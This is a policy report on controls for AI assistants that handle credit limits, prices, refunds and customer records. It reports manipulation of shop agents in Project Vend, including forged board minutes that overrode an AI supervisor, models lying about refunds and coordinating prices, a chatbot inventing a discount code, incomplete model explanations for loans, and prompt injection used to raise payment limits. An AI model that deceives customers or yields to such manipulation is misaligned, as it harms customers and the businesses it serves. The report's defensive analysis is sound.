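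The reasons a lender gives for refusing credit must describe the factors it actually scored. One method the CFPB accepts is to compare the applicant with people who just passed. Suppose she scores 630 and the minimum is 640. She received 55 points for the length of her credit history, where people who just passed average 80, and 95 for her use of existing credit, where they average 105. She scored 25 points above their average on the other factors combined. The notice would then give "length of credit history" and "use of existing credit" as the main reasons. The lender does not have to explain why either factor counted against her, and the CFPB advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

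These notices can help an applicant correct a mistake in her file, but they do little to expose a badly chosen threshold. If the lender had raised its minimum from 620 a week earlier, her notice would list the same two reasons and not mention the change.

In 2022 the CFPB published a circular on adverse action notices for decisions based on complex algorithms. It withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal removed an interpretation, but the regulation still requires creditors to give specific reasons.

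### Lenders have automated these decisions for decades

The main objection to requiring staff approval for credit decisions is that lenders have used automatic scoring for decades. A scoring system can refuse a loan in seconds, and Regulation B expressly provides for automatic denials. Requiring an employee to approve every decision would slow lending and might bring back the inconsistency and prejudice that scoring was partly meant to reduce. It would be odd to require a person's approval just because a language model relayed the scoring system's result.

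This objection holds for assistants that only operate an existing scoring system. If the assistant collects the application, sends it to the scoring system and reports the result, the lender's managers have already approved the rule that decides the case. Their approval works like a standing mandate, with fixed inputs and a fixed cut-off. The assistant can still spoil the decision by supplying bad data, for example by reading $4,500 on a payslip as $5,400. The lender should check extracted figures against the documents or have the applicant confirm them.

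The objection is weaker when the assistant reads the file and reasons to a decision in free text. Regulation B divides credit systems into validated scoring systems and judgmental systems. A validated scoring system, as the CFPB defines it, must derive from data on creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants within a reasonable preceding period. Its developers must use accepted statistical methods, and the lender must revalidate it periodically. Any system that doesn't meet these requirements is judgmental.

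An assistant that makes credit decisions in free text would probably count as a judgmental system, unless the lender did the statistical work to validate it. The official comments then require reasons that reflect what "the person making the decision" actually reviewed. If there is no such person, the lender has to establish what influenced the model. The lender also has less freedom to use age. A judgmental system may use it only to assess a pertinent element of creditworthiness, while a validated system may include it as a predictive factor, provided it does not count against applicants aged 62 or over.

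A conventional scoring formula produces the same points from the same inputs, so an auditor can recalculate them. But a language model's output can change with the layout of the data or with wording that has nothing to do with repayment. *Accept or Deny?* (2025) examines how models judge loans when the same table is converted to text in different formats.

The model's stated reasons may also omit a factor that affected the decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tests for such omissions in loan approvals by having a model write two versions of an application, one with a concept clearly present and one with it clearly absent, keeping everything else as similar as possible. If the decision changes and the explanation never mentions the concept, the explanation is incomplete. A lender that copied such an explanation into a notice could break the rule against leaving out a principal reason.

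Human loan officers also misremember their reasons and treat similar applicants differently, so comparing the assistant only with a good scoring formula would be unfair. The assistant might judge unusual incomes better than either. A lender could find out by testing it on past applications with known outcomes before letting it decide new ones. Until then, an employee should confirm any approval or refusal that rests on the assistant's own reasoning. The lender would have to repeat the test after the model changed. Hsu and colleagues likewise say that a model update can void or narrow earlier assurance about an agent.

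### Testing language models as lenders

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five language models, covering lending, hiring and medical triage. The applications differed only in the applicant's name. The researchers chose their main test before collecting data, then made 36 planned comparisons. A 5% significance threshold would produce nearly two false positives on average across 36 comparisons even if names had no effect, so they corrected for this. After the correction, none of the 36 differences was statistically significant.

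They also planted artificial disparities, and the measurements tracked their size. This makes it less likely that the test was too crude to detect bias. The study is good evidence against large, consistent name effects in these tasks, though only one of the three involved lending.

Other results are less reassuring. The models nearly always recognised a transparent audit as an audit, so they might behave differently with real applicants. They also favoured candidates listed first, and this effect was as large as any demographic effect in the study. A lender that asks an assistant to rank applicants side by side could therefore reward someone for their place in the list, so assessing each application separately would be safer. Equal treatment of names also does not show that a model can predict who will repay.

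Tests that record only approvals can miss unequal loan terms, because two applicants could both receive a loan while one pays much more for it. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) therefore asks models for an interest rate as well as a decision. Its simplest scenario gives them only a credit score and the applicant's race.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) uses a method that could reveal differences hidden behind equal approval rates. Software restricts the model's answers to A for approve and B for deny, and the researchers measure the decision margin, which indicates how strongly the model favours one answer. They compare applications with Black and White names within each credit score band, controlling for income, location, loan amount and loan-to-value ratio. If both groups have the same approval rate but one group's approvals are much closer to the threshold, a slightly stricter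 instruction could lead the model to refuse mostly members of that group. A lender should repeat its bias tests whenever it changes the threshold or the instructions.

A credit decision may also pass through several models. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) simulated 24,000 credit cases in which models acted as a credit analyst, a risk officer and a borrower advocate before an underwriting review. The study traces both how the assessment develops and who gets the loan. An unfair remark by the simulated analyst could influence later stages without appearing in the final reasons, so a lender using such a system also needs the intermediate records.

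### A gap in American model-risk guidance

On 17 April 2026, three American regulators replaced their 2011 guidance to banks on managing the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. The new guidance covers complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theory, which would include a conventional credit-scoring model. It excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency.

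A bank could therefore use the guidance to validate its scoring formula, but the guidance doesn't cover an assistant that enters the applicant's income or proposes a new threshold. Its definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic and rules with no theory behind them, so a bank might argue that a threshold by itself is not a model. That would be a poor reason to exempt the threshold from review, because changing it affects so many outcomes.

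The guidance is not enforceable, even for models within its scope, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models.

Banks still need controls on AI agents even though regulators left agents out of scope. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that regulators left the technology out partly because it changes too fast for a fixed framework. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told a meeting on 1 May that she expects banks' other risk-management and governance practices to support the technology's adoption, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. Hsu and colleagues argue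 that the exclusion worsens regulators' lack of a shared vocabulary for agent risk.

The three US bank regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* notes that such a request imposes no new rules. Singapore's October guidelines, by contrast, already single out credit decisions for much stricter controls.

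### Human review in Europe and Britain

From 20 November 2026, the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive 2023/2225, gives consumers a further right to human intervention. As adopted, this right applies when a lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. Consumers can ask for a clear explanation, give their view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. Each member state has to write these rights into national law.

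Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so a lender might try to avoid it by having an employee click "approve". The directive applies even if only part of the assessment is automated. It gives consumers a way to challenge a decision, but they have to request the review, which can take place after the refusal. It does not require staff to approve the decision before the lender makes it.

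The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee and override them. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, the AI omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi) criticises the omnibus for weakening the Act before important safeguards apply (*The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not*, 2026).

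Article 22 may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR that campaigners said would weaken it. A draft compromise among member states dropped that proposal, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. As of 16 July 2026, the Council and the European Parliament were still considering the wider package.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxes Britain's version of the rule. It replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR with provisions that generally permit significant automated decisions if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved, so an employee's reflexive click to approve it would be a weak defence in Britain too.

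These laws generally do not require an employee to approve each loan decision in advance. A bank that requires staff to approve an assistant's free-text judgements does so mainly because of the risk of error, and it must still give reasons and offer a way to get human review.

### Raising a credit limit

Raising a credit limit commits the bank to lend the customer more if she chooses to borrow it, without a further application. Regulation Z, which implements American truth-in-lending law, therefore requires a card issuer to consider whether she can make the minimum payments, given her income or assets and her existing obligations. The CFPB's *§ 1026.51 Ability to Pay* applies this requirement to every increase, whether the customer or the bank proposes it. The eCFR's *§ 1026.51 Ability to Pay*, a copy of the official text, still contained the rule in late August 2026.

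A bank can use an approved method that assumes the customer borrows the full new limit from the first day. Suppose the card charges 24% a year and the minimum payment is 1% of the balance plus the month's interest. The first month's minimum payment would be $90 at a limit of $3,000 and $300 at a limit of $10,000. The bank must also consider a measure such as the customer's debts relative to their income, or the income left after paying those debts.

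An assistant can make the check inadequate by rephrasing the approved question. A bank may rely on a customer's answer about her "income" without further inquiry, but it may not rely solely on her answer about "household income", which could include money she cannot use. The software should hold the call until a valid figure is on record.

The check provides little evidence about whether the increase is good for her. *Income and the CARD Act's Ability-to-pay Rule*, a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found that once an account is open, the size and direction of a customer's income updates matter little for changes to her limit, but a rise in her credit score makes an increase more likely. The researchers suggest that when a customer updates her income, she signals engagement with the card, which may make the account more profitable even if her income has fallen.

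Two customers might both pass the check for an extra $5,000 of credit. One pays for an urgent car repair and clears the balance the next month. The other already struggles with card debt, spends the whole amount and makes only minimum payments, which adds about $1,200 in interest over a year if the balance barely falls. An assistant could not reliably tell them apart from their income and credit score. The bank should let each customer accept or decline a stated increase, and an employee should review the case if the record shows signs of financial distress. The confirmation would not protect the struggling customer if the bank pressed her to accept because she would probably use the money.

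A credit limit increase can also help one person while exposing another to debt. In the United States, a student under 21 may have a card because her father agreed, when the account opened, to cover the debt if she cannot. The bank may not then raise the limit before she turns 21 unless he agrees in writing to be liable for the increase, or he is at least 21 and requested it himself. However clearly the assistant explains the new amount to the student, her confirmation cannot replace her father's.

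Refusing a customer's application for a higher credit limit is an adverse action, so she is entitled to notice. She is usually also entitled to notice when the bank cuts her limit on its own initiative, unless it makes the change for substantially all of a class of accounts or because of inactivity, default or delinquency on that account. The notice may arrive up to 30 days after the cut, and a hotel could decline her card before then. If staff had to approve cuts to individual accounts, they would have a chance to spot a mistaken delinquency mark before the limit changed.

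### Transfer and spending limits

A transfer limit caps how much money can leave an account in a given period. The danger in raising it, or a card's spending limit, is theft. An ability-to-pay check would not help, because raising these limits creates no debt. Suppose a customer has £20,000 and a daily transfer limit of £1,000. A thief who gets into her account on Monday morning can take £1,000 before she notices that evening. If he first persuades the assistant to raise the limit to £20,000, he can take the full £20,000.

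An increase in a payment limit should get at least as much scrutiny as the largest payment it would allow. An assistant that considers each tool call separately might treat the increase as a minor change of settings, because it moves no money and is easy to reverse. The customer should confirm the new amount through something a thief is unlikely to control, such as a fingerprint on a device the bank already knows. A one-time increase for one named recipient is safer than a permanent one, since the old limit returns after the payment.

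A fraudster can also deceive the customer. If he convinces her that she must move her savings to a "safe account", she will confirm the higher limit sincerely and pass every identity check. Delaying the increase by a day would give her time to talk to somebody. It would also hold up a customer who has to pay a house deposit that afternoon, so a bank needs staff who can verify urgent requests another way.

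Limits also restrict the assistant. If a bank lets an assistant pay bills of up to £500 but also lets it change that limit, a planted instruction could make it raise the limit and then pay more than £500. The assistant should not be able to change any limit on its own payments, even if it may draft the request for the customer.

### When a customer asks for less

A customer who asks for a lower credit limit usually needs very little protection from her own request, since she is already free to borrow less. Suppose she tells the assistant that she overspends and wants her limit cut from $3,000 to $1,000. The assistant can make the change without staff approval once she has confirmed the amount. Under Regulation B, a change she has expressly agreed to is not an adverse action, so she needs no refusal notice.

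Before cutting a customer's credit limit from $3,000 to $1,000 at her request, the assistant should tell her that getting the old limit back would require a new check and that the bank might refuse. If she owes $900, the cut would also raise the share of her limit in use from 30% to 90%, which could lower her credit score. The assistant should state these consequences briefly and then respect her answer, because repeatedly asking whether she is sure could wear down someone who is trying to control a gambling habit.

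If a customer asks to lower her credit limit to $1,000 but already owes $2,300, the new limit might cause fees or declined payments, depending on the card's terms. The bank could block new purchases immediately and lower the limit as she repays. If she shares the account with her husband, he might discover the change only when a payment fails, so the assistant should notify him where the account terms allow. A reduction to a transfer or spending limit should take effect immediately, because the customer may have just noticed a theft.

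## Prices, discounts, refunds and charges

In a shop, an AI assistant seldom handles a sum as large as a credit limit, but it can give away small amounts hundreds of times a day. It can do this by setting a list price, setting a price for one person, granting a discount, issuing a refund, or changing a fee or bill. Who pays for a mistake, and how likely they are to get the money back, depends on the action.

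| Action | Example of an error | Who loses | Can the money come back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a list price | A $190 coat goes on sale for $19 | The shop, on every order; if the price is too high, every buyer | Partly: the shop can try to stop orders it has not shipped, and can refund buyers who overpaid |
| Set a price for one person | One shopper pays $12 where others pay $10 | That shopper | Only if somebody compares the prices |
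| Grant a discount | 40% off where the policy allows 10% | The shop | Rarely, once the goods have gone |
| Issue a refund | Money goes back on the wrong order, or a valid claim fails | The shop, or the customer with the valid claim | Sometimes: the shop has to ask for the money, and the customer has to complain |
| Alter a fee or bill | A clinic adds $180 to a patient's bill | The patient | Yes, but debt collection may have started by then |

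A shop loses money on wrong discounts, so it has good reason to prevent them. It has less reason to look for overcharges, which a shopper may never notice.

An assistant can also cause a dispute by quoting a price that nobody set. The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026) reports research suggesting that chatbots fill gaps in price information with confident answers. Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, gave unclear or incorrect answers about basic prices in tests, according to Inside Retail's *Why retailers can’t escape responsibility for AI chatbots*. An approval gate would miss these errors because the assistant takes no write action beyond sending its reply. Having software copy the price from the catalogue into the reply would be safer.

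### What a 20% discount costs

Suppose a shop buys an item for $75 and sells it for $100, for a margin of $25. If an assistant grants an unauthorised 20% discount, the shop gives up $20, or 80% of its margin. It must then sell five discounted items to earn what it would from one at full price. A 25% discount removes the margin entirely, and with an 80% discount the shop loses $55 on each sale.

The larger danger is that customers share the trick. Suppose one customer finds wording that persuades the assistant to give a discount, and the number of orders using it starts at one and doubles each day. After three days, seven orders have cost the shop $140. After ten days, 1,023 orders have cost it $20,460. These figures assume that every buyer would otherwise have paid full price, whereas a buyer who came only for the discount still brings in $5.

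Limiting the size of each discount would not stop this, since every order gets only 20% off. The shop also needs to limit the number of uses or the total it gives away in a day. An employee can approve an offer once, with its rate, products, expiry date and maximum number of uses, and the assistant can then apply it without asking. The checkout software should reject any discount that does not match an approved offer, however the customer obtained it.

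### Project Vend

The fullest public record of an AI assistant with control over prices comes from Project Vend, an experiment by Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. In spring 2025 a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Under the instructions Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, Claudius had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, mostly Anthropic employees, over Slack. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge.

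Customers soon talked Claudius into giving them discount codes. According to Anthropic, Claudius let many other people use these discounts to lower prices it had already quoted, and it gave some items away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It offered prices for metal cubes without researching them and sold some for less than they had cost. It also passed up an easy profit when somebody offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, promising only to keep the request in mind. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800 in its first month, according to AI Central's *AI Runs the Store*.

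Claudius offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount, which amounted to a price cut for nearly everyone because they made up 99% of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius called it an excellent point and later announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. The announcement did not prevent further discounts, but a limit in the checkout software would have.

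Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published in December, describes a second phase with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, and it could collect payment before ordering goods. It still had no way to pay suppliers, so a person had to check every purchase. Anthropic also added a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive and told Claudius that Seymour Cash had to approve all financial decisions.

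After Seymour's arrival, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. On the $100 item above, one full refund costs the shop as much revenue as five 20% discounts. The fall in discounts alone would therefore make the new arrangement look more successful than it was.

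Anthropic gives more credit to procedures. Its staff prompted Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Prices and waiting times increased but became more realistic, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic suggests that the shop may have started to make money despite its chief executive, Seymour, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. When an engineer proposed a contract fixing the price of onions for January, both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

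In November 2025 journalists at the Wall Street Journal tested both versions in their newsroom. Nearly 70 of them interacted with the older one, according to Joanna Stern's account, republished by To Vima. One reporter sent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it then declared a free-for-all. Another cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, which it gave away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

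The newer version, with Seymour in charge, refused price cuts for a while. Then the first reporter produced forged board minutes that suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions. Both agents accepted them, and everything became free again. Seymour's approval was a poor safeguard because the same forged text could persuade both agents. The forged minutes could not have changed a minimum price that only an employee could edit.

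*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces how Andon Labs has since extended the idea from offices to shops and cafes. At Andon Market in San Francisco, an AI agent called Luna handles pricing, stock and hiring while people serve customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). An early account from the Retail Owners Institute put the store's revenue at only $2,000.

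Later models have made the opposite mistake in Andon Labs' simulations of running a vending business for profit. Inc. quotes the company's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 lied to customers about refunds. Its successor, Opus 5, paid customers just $8.54 across six rounds of a competitive version and proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Unlike Claudius's generosity, withholding refunds costs customers money rather than the shop. An employee who reviews only the refunds an assistant proposes would not see the ones it refused.

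Project Vend is useful for finding failures that nobody had thought to test for, such as the forged minutes, but it doesn't measure how often an assistant would give wrong discounts in an ordinary shop. Many customers were trying to break the system, and Anthropic deliberately added no new defences against manipulation. In the second phase, the models, tools and instructions all changed together while Anthropic's employees grew tired of haggling, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the improvement. Nobody ran the same shop with a human manager for comparison.

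### Two disputed offers

In February 2026 the owner of a small British business asked for legal advice on Reddit. He wrote that a customer had talked his website's chatbot into a 25% discount, negotiated it up to 80%, and placed an order worth more than £8,000. According to Sing Tao Headline's *AI客服传「自作主张」生成两折优惠 英国小店取消订单 恐陷入法律纠纷* (2026), the chatbot had answered basic questions outside office hours for over six months without trouble. The customer spent an hour praising the chatbot's arithmetic and steering it towards discounts on a hypothetical order. The chatbot then made up a discount code that did not exist in the shop's system.

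The owner cancelled the order and returned the money. In his post, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount*, he said the customer had given him three days to respond and threatened to take him to the small claims court. The post is anonymous and unverified, so it is weak evidence that the sale happened as he described, but Project Vend makes the failure plausible. His company required a person to approve every discount, and the chatbot was not supposed to make financial decisions, but this policy did not stop it from typing an offer.

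*Dealership revoked offer to buy back customer's BMW, blaming wayward AI chatbot* (Currier, 2026) quotes a CBC News story of 11 June 2026 about a dispute in Toronto. Zack Giacomelli wanted to sell his 2021 BMW back to the dealership that had sold it to him. He received a text from "Quinn", who asked about the car and offered him 27,162.79 Canadian dollars. A salesperson then called to say that Quinn was a chatbot and the offer was not valid.

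The offer was exactly what Giacomelli still owed on the car. According to The Drive, the dealership's sales manager said an employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to mistake that debt for the price the dealership would pay. The dealership reinstated the offer after CBC contacted it. An employee could have caught the error by comparing the offer with the car's market value, but not by checking only that the chatbot had copied the number correctly.

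Reports of assistants granting refunds too freely are harder to trace. Amla (2026), an executive at the technology services company Kyndryl, describes an assistant that began to grant refunds more freely after a customer talked it into one and then left a glowing review. Digital Today attributes a similar story to an IBM vice president. Neither account names the company involved or gives an amount, so they illustrate a possible failure but don't show that it is common.

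### Charging different people different prices

Charging customers different prices for the same item may be unfair even when the software works as its owner intended. In December 2025 Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative, an American policy group, published an investigation of the grocery delivery company Instacart. They had 437 volunteers look up the same groceries from the same stores. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and an item's highest price was up to 23% above its lowest. Pricing software, not an AI assistant, ran these price tests. Instacart said that it did not use personal data to decide who saw which price, and it ended the tests later that month.

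If Instacart's account is right, shoppers who paid more did so by chance. Personalised pricing instead uses data about a person, such as her location or past purchases, to set her price. A shop that learns she buys baby formula every Tuesday could charge her more because she has little choice but to buy it.

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since November 2025, requires most businesses that use algorithms and personal data to set prices to print a notice beside the price: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1,000. The law would probably not have required a notice for truly random tests, and it does not limit the difference between two people's prices. A shopper who reads the notice learns that the shop used her data, but not whether someone else would have been charged less.

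Maryland went further in 2026 with a law that restricts food retailers' use of personal data to charge particular shoppers more. Such a law has to distinguish charging some shoppers more from not giving them a discount. This is difficult because a shop can raise the list price by 10% and then give 10% off to everyone except the shoppers it expects to pay full price.

These laws mainly address pricing algorithms, but an assistant that can bargain may also set individual prices. If a shopper mentions that her daughter's birthday is tomorrow, the assistant might offer her a smaller discount because she cannot wait. Even without using personal details, it may give persistent customers better prices. In the newsroom experiment, the best prices went to people willing to send 140 messages. Customers with less time, or less confidence in the language, would do worse.

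The quality of a shopper's own assistant may also affect what she pays. Anthropic had Claude models buy and sell employees' belongings for them in an office marketplace, without needing approval during negotiations. Mint's *Anthropic secretly created a Claude-powered marketplace* reports that people represented by the stronger model, Opus 4.5, completed more deals on average and got better prices than those represented by Haiku 4.5, who did not seem to notice the difference.

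As with a credit threshold, staff should approve the rule that decides who gets which offer and compare the results for different groups of customers. The assistant can then apply the published offers to anyone who qualifies. It should not invent a price for one person, even if that person agrees to pay it.

### Bank fees and medical bills

A bank raising a fee has legal duties that a shop raising the price of a coat does not. For American deposit accounts, Regulation DD generally requires the bank to notify customers at least 30 days before an increase. Regulation Z requires 45 days' notice for most significant changes to credit card terms, including higher fees. If an assistant raised a monthly fee from 5 dollars to 8 dollars starting tomorrow, the bank would be in breach even if its managers had wanted the increase. Staff should approve any change to the fee schedule, and the software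 should reject a start date that falls within the notice period.

Waiving one customer's late fee is much less risky, since the bank bears the loss and the customer is unlikely to object. An assistant can do this within a limit. Adding a fee to one account needs more care, because a customer who pays automatically may not read the statement.

The person who pays a medical bill often cannot tell whether a charge is right. The bill may describe the visit only by a code, and an insurer may pay part of it weeks later. American patients who are uninsured, or who choose not to use their insurance, can ask for an independent review only if the bill exceeds the provider's good-faith estimate by at least $400.

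Suppose a clinic's assistant misreads a doctor's note and bills a short appointment as a long one, adding $180. The patient has moved, so the bill goes to her old address. The billing software sends reminders after 30 and 60 days and passes the unpaid balance to a collection agency after 90. Nobody at the clinic looks at the bill, and the patient first hears about the charge from the debt collector.

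This timetable is invented, but American law would allow it. Non-profit hospitals must generally wait at least 120 days after the first bill before they sue a patient or report the debt to a credit bureau, but they can refer it to a collection agency sooner. Once the collector sends its notice, the patient has 30 days to dispute the debt in writing. If the patient does, the collector must stop collecting until it has verified the debt. If it verifies the amount by asking the clinic for its records, it will find the same wrong code, much as Sears confirmed its own mistake about James McKeown.

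Credit card customers have stronger protection. If a customer reports a billing error in writing within 60 days of the statement, the card issuer must not try to collect the disputed amount or report it as delinquent while it investigates. A clinic could adopt a similar rule. The assistant should be able to pause collection as soon as a patient disputes a charge, since an employee can easily restart it.

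A trained billing employee should approve any charge that an assistant adds and any billing code that it changes to a more expensive one. Before a debt goes to a collector, an employee should have evidence that the patient knows about it, such as a telephone call or a login to the clinic's website. A returned letter is a reason not to send the debt to a collector. Reducing a bill may also need approval, because a clinic can break federal anti-kickback law by routinely waiving the share owed by patients on Medicare, the public programme for older and disabled people.

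### Small refunds under a cap

When a shopper sends a photograph of a $15 mug that arrived broken, there is a strong case for letting the assistant pay the refund immediately. By the expected-loss calculation for small refunds, paying an employee to review the claim would probably cost more than it saved, and the shopper would have to wait. The shop can accept losing some money to dishonest claims in exchange for quick service.

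A cap on each refund is easy to get around, however. A customer who wants $200 can make ten claims for $20. The shop should also cap the running total for each customer, order and payment card. Suppose the assistant may refund up to $25 per claim and $60 per customer in any 90 days. The customer's first three claims go through, and the fourth waits for an employee, who sees all four together. Software has to track these totals, because the assistant may have no record of earlier conversations.

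The running total does not stop somebody with many accounts, or many people who have read about the same trick. Suppose the shop normally pays $800 a day in small refunds and sets a daily budget of $1,500. If 600 people then make false claims for $24 each, the shop pays no more than $1,500 before an employee steps in, instead of $14,400. Honest customers who complain later that day also have to wait, so the software should queue their claims rather than reject them.

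Random checks are a weak way to catch repeated false claims unless the shop checks many refunds. If an employee checks 5% of small refunds, someone who makes ten false claims has only a 40% chance of facing at least one check. Checking 20% raises this to 89%, but the shop has to pay for reviewing one refund in five, and most of those claims will be honest. A running total catches repeated claims without this expense.

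The caps should limit only what the assistant can pay on its own. A customer with a valid $200 claim is still entitled to $200, and an employee should decide the claim. If the assistant would refuse a small claim and the customer objects, it should pass that claim to an employee as well. Some customers will give up without objecting, so an employee should also regularly read a sample of the refusals.

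## Customer records and contracts

If an AI assistant makes a wrong entry in a customer's record, the error may do no harm until somebody relies on it, which could be an hour or ten years later, whereas a wrong refund costs money on the day the assistant issues it. An assistant can also commit a company to terms that nobody examines until there is a dispute.

### How a new phone number leads to a theft

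Suppose a thief has bought a bank customer's name, date of birth and postcode after a data leak. He opens a chat with the bank's assistant and writes that he has a new phone.

1. The assistant asks for the date of birth and postcode, and he gives them.
2. The assistant replaces the customer's phone number with his.
3. On the login page he selects "Forgot password". The bank texts a code to the number on record, which is now his, and he sets a new password.
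4. He logs in, adds an accomplice as a payee and sends £6,000. The bank texts a second code to confirm the payment, and he enters it.
5. The bank's alert about an unusual payment goes to his phone as well.

The bank's only mistake was to accept the new number. Every later check works as intended but relies on that number. The customer hears nothing and may find out only when her card fails.

Before an AI assistant changes a customer's phone number, the bank should get confirmation through a contact route that was on record before the request, such as the old number or, better, its app on a device the customer already uses. The app is safer because thieves sometimes persuade a mobile company to move a victim's number to their own SIM card. Asking "Shall I change your number?" in the same chat would not help, because a thief posing as the customer would say yes, and a code sent to the new number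 would prove only that the thief has that phone.

Many customers change their number because they have lost their phone, so the bank may not be able to confirm the change through the old number. It can then ask for identity documents at a branch. If that is impractical, it can notify every old address and number, wait three days, and block password resets and new payees in the meantime. American card issuers already follow a similar rule for postal addresses. If somebody requests a replacement card within 30 days of an address change, the issuer may not send it until it notifies the cardholder at the old address or by another agreed route, or otherwise checks that the change is genuine.

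### The Instagram resets

In spring 2026, thieves took over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI-assisted support tool. They asked the chatbot to link their own email address to somebody else's account, then reset the password, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse*. The accounts reportedly included those of the Obama White House and the cosmetics retailer Sephora. Meta told Maine's attorney general that the breach affected 20,225 people, began on 17 April and was not discovered until 31 May, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*.

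Meta gives a different account of the cause in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general. The company says the AI tool worked as intended and blames a bug in separate code, which failed to check that the email address a person supplied matched the one on the account. The system therefore sent reset links to strangers' addresses. The thieves could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication.

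If Meta is right, the thefts would have been prevented by a fixed rule that sends reset links only to an address already on the account, whatever the chatbot's output, but not by a better language model. Meta switched the tool off on the day it found the problem, cancelled the outstanding links and made the affected users prove their identity again. It could not reverse the exposure of any private messages the thieves had already read.

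### Payees and authorised users

Before an assistant saves a supplier's new bank details, somebody should check them by ringing the supplier on the number in the old record, because a number in the email requesting the change may belong to a fraudster. Suppose an assistant that reads the accounts inbox finds an email that appears to come from a cement supplier, giving a new account number, and updates the supplier's record. Three weeks later the company pays a £48,000 invoice to a fraudster. The employee who releases the payment has no reason to suspect fraud, because the invoice is real and the supplier's name and the amount are correct.

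Adding an authorised user to an account lets another person spend or give instructions until somebody removes them, so the account holder should confirm the person's name and exactly what they may do. Removing an authorised user is urgent if that person is stealing, but it can leave a carer unable to buy food for the account holder. The assistant can act on the holder's confirmed request at once and tell the holder what will stop working.

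### Allergies, diagnoses and merged files

Clinicians rely on a patient's record without knowing how each entry got there. Suppose a patient tells a clinic's assistant that penicillin gave her daughter a rash, and the assistant records the allergy in the mother's file. Her doctors may avoid penicillin for years and give her drugs that work less well. If the assistant instead deletes a real allergy, the record looks the same as that of a patient with no allergies, and the next doctor may prescribe the drug.

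A tentative diagnosis can come to look confirmed in a similar way. A doctor writes "possible epilepsy, await scan", and the assistant enters the code for epilepsy. The scan is clear, but nobody removes the code, and another clinic copies it from a referral letter. A third doctor finds two matching records and has more reason to believe them, although both come from the same mistake.

Merging files is riskier than either. Hospitals sometimes hold two files for one patient and combine them. If the files actually belong to two people with the same name and date of birth, each appears to have the other's medicines, test results and allergies. Barclays made this kind of match when it linked Mrs T to a stranger who had died. Restoring an old copy separates the entries made before the merge, but someone still has to work out which patient each later entry is about. An assistant can suggest a merge,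 but dual control should apply, and at least one employee should check a fact that the two files could not share by chance, such as a past operation.

The assistant could make some additions to a patient's record without a clinician's prior approval. For example, it could add "patient reports a rash after penicillin" as an unverified entry once the patient has confirmed that the statement is about her. A clinician then decides whether the rash was an allergic reaction. Only a clinician should confirm a diagnosis or remove an allergy from the record, because a patient may wrongly believe that she has outgrown a reaction.

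### Why an edit is harder to find than an addition

Wrong changes and deletions are harder to notice than wrong additions. A patient who sees "diabetes" in her record can object that she does not have it. But if the assistant changes a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg, or deletes a line, the record still looks complete. To notice the error, a reader would need to know what was there before or compare versions, and few clinicians have time to do that without a reason.

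An audit trail makes the comparison possible. For each change, it should store the old and new values, the time, the request or document behind the change, and who confirmed it. It should also record the assistant's version, so that a clinic that discovers one wrong deletion can find every other record the same fault may have affected. Showing a deleted allergy crossed out for a year would help more than a log that only technicians can open.

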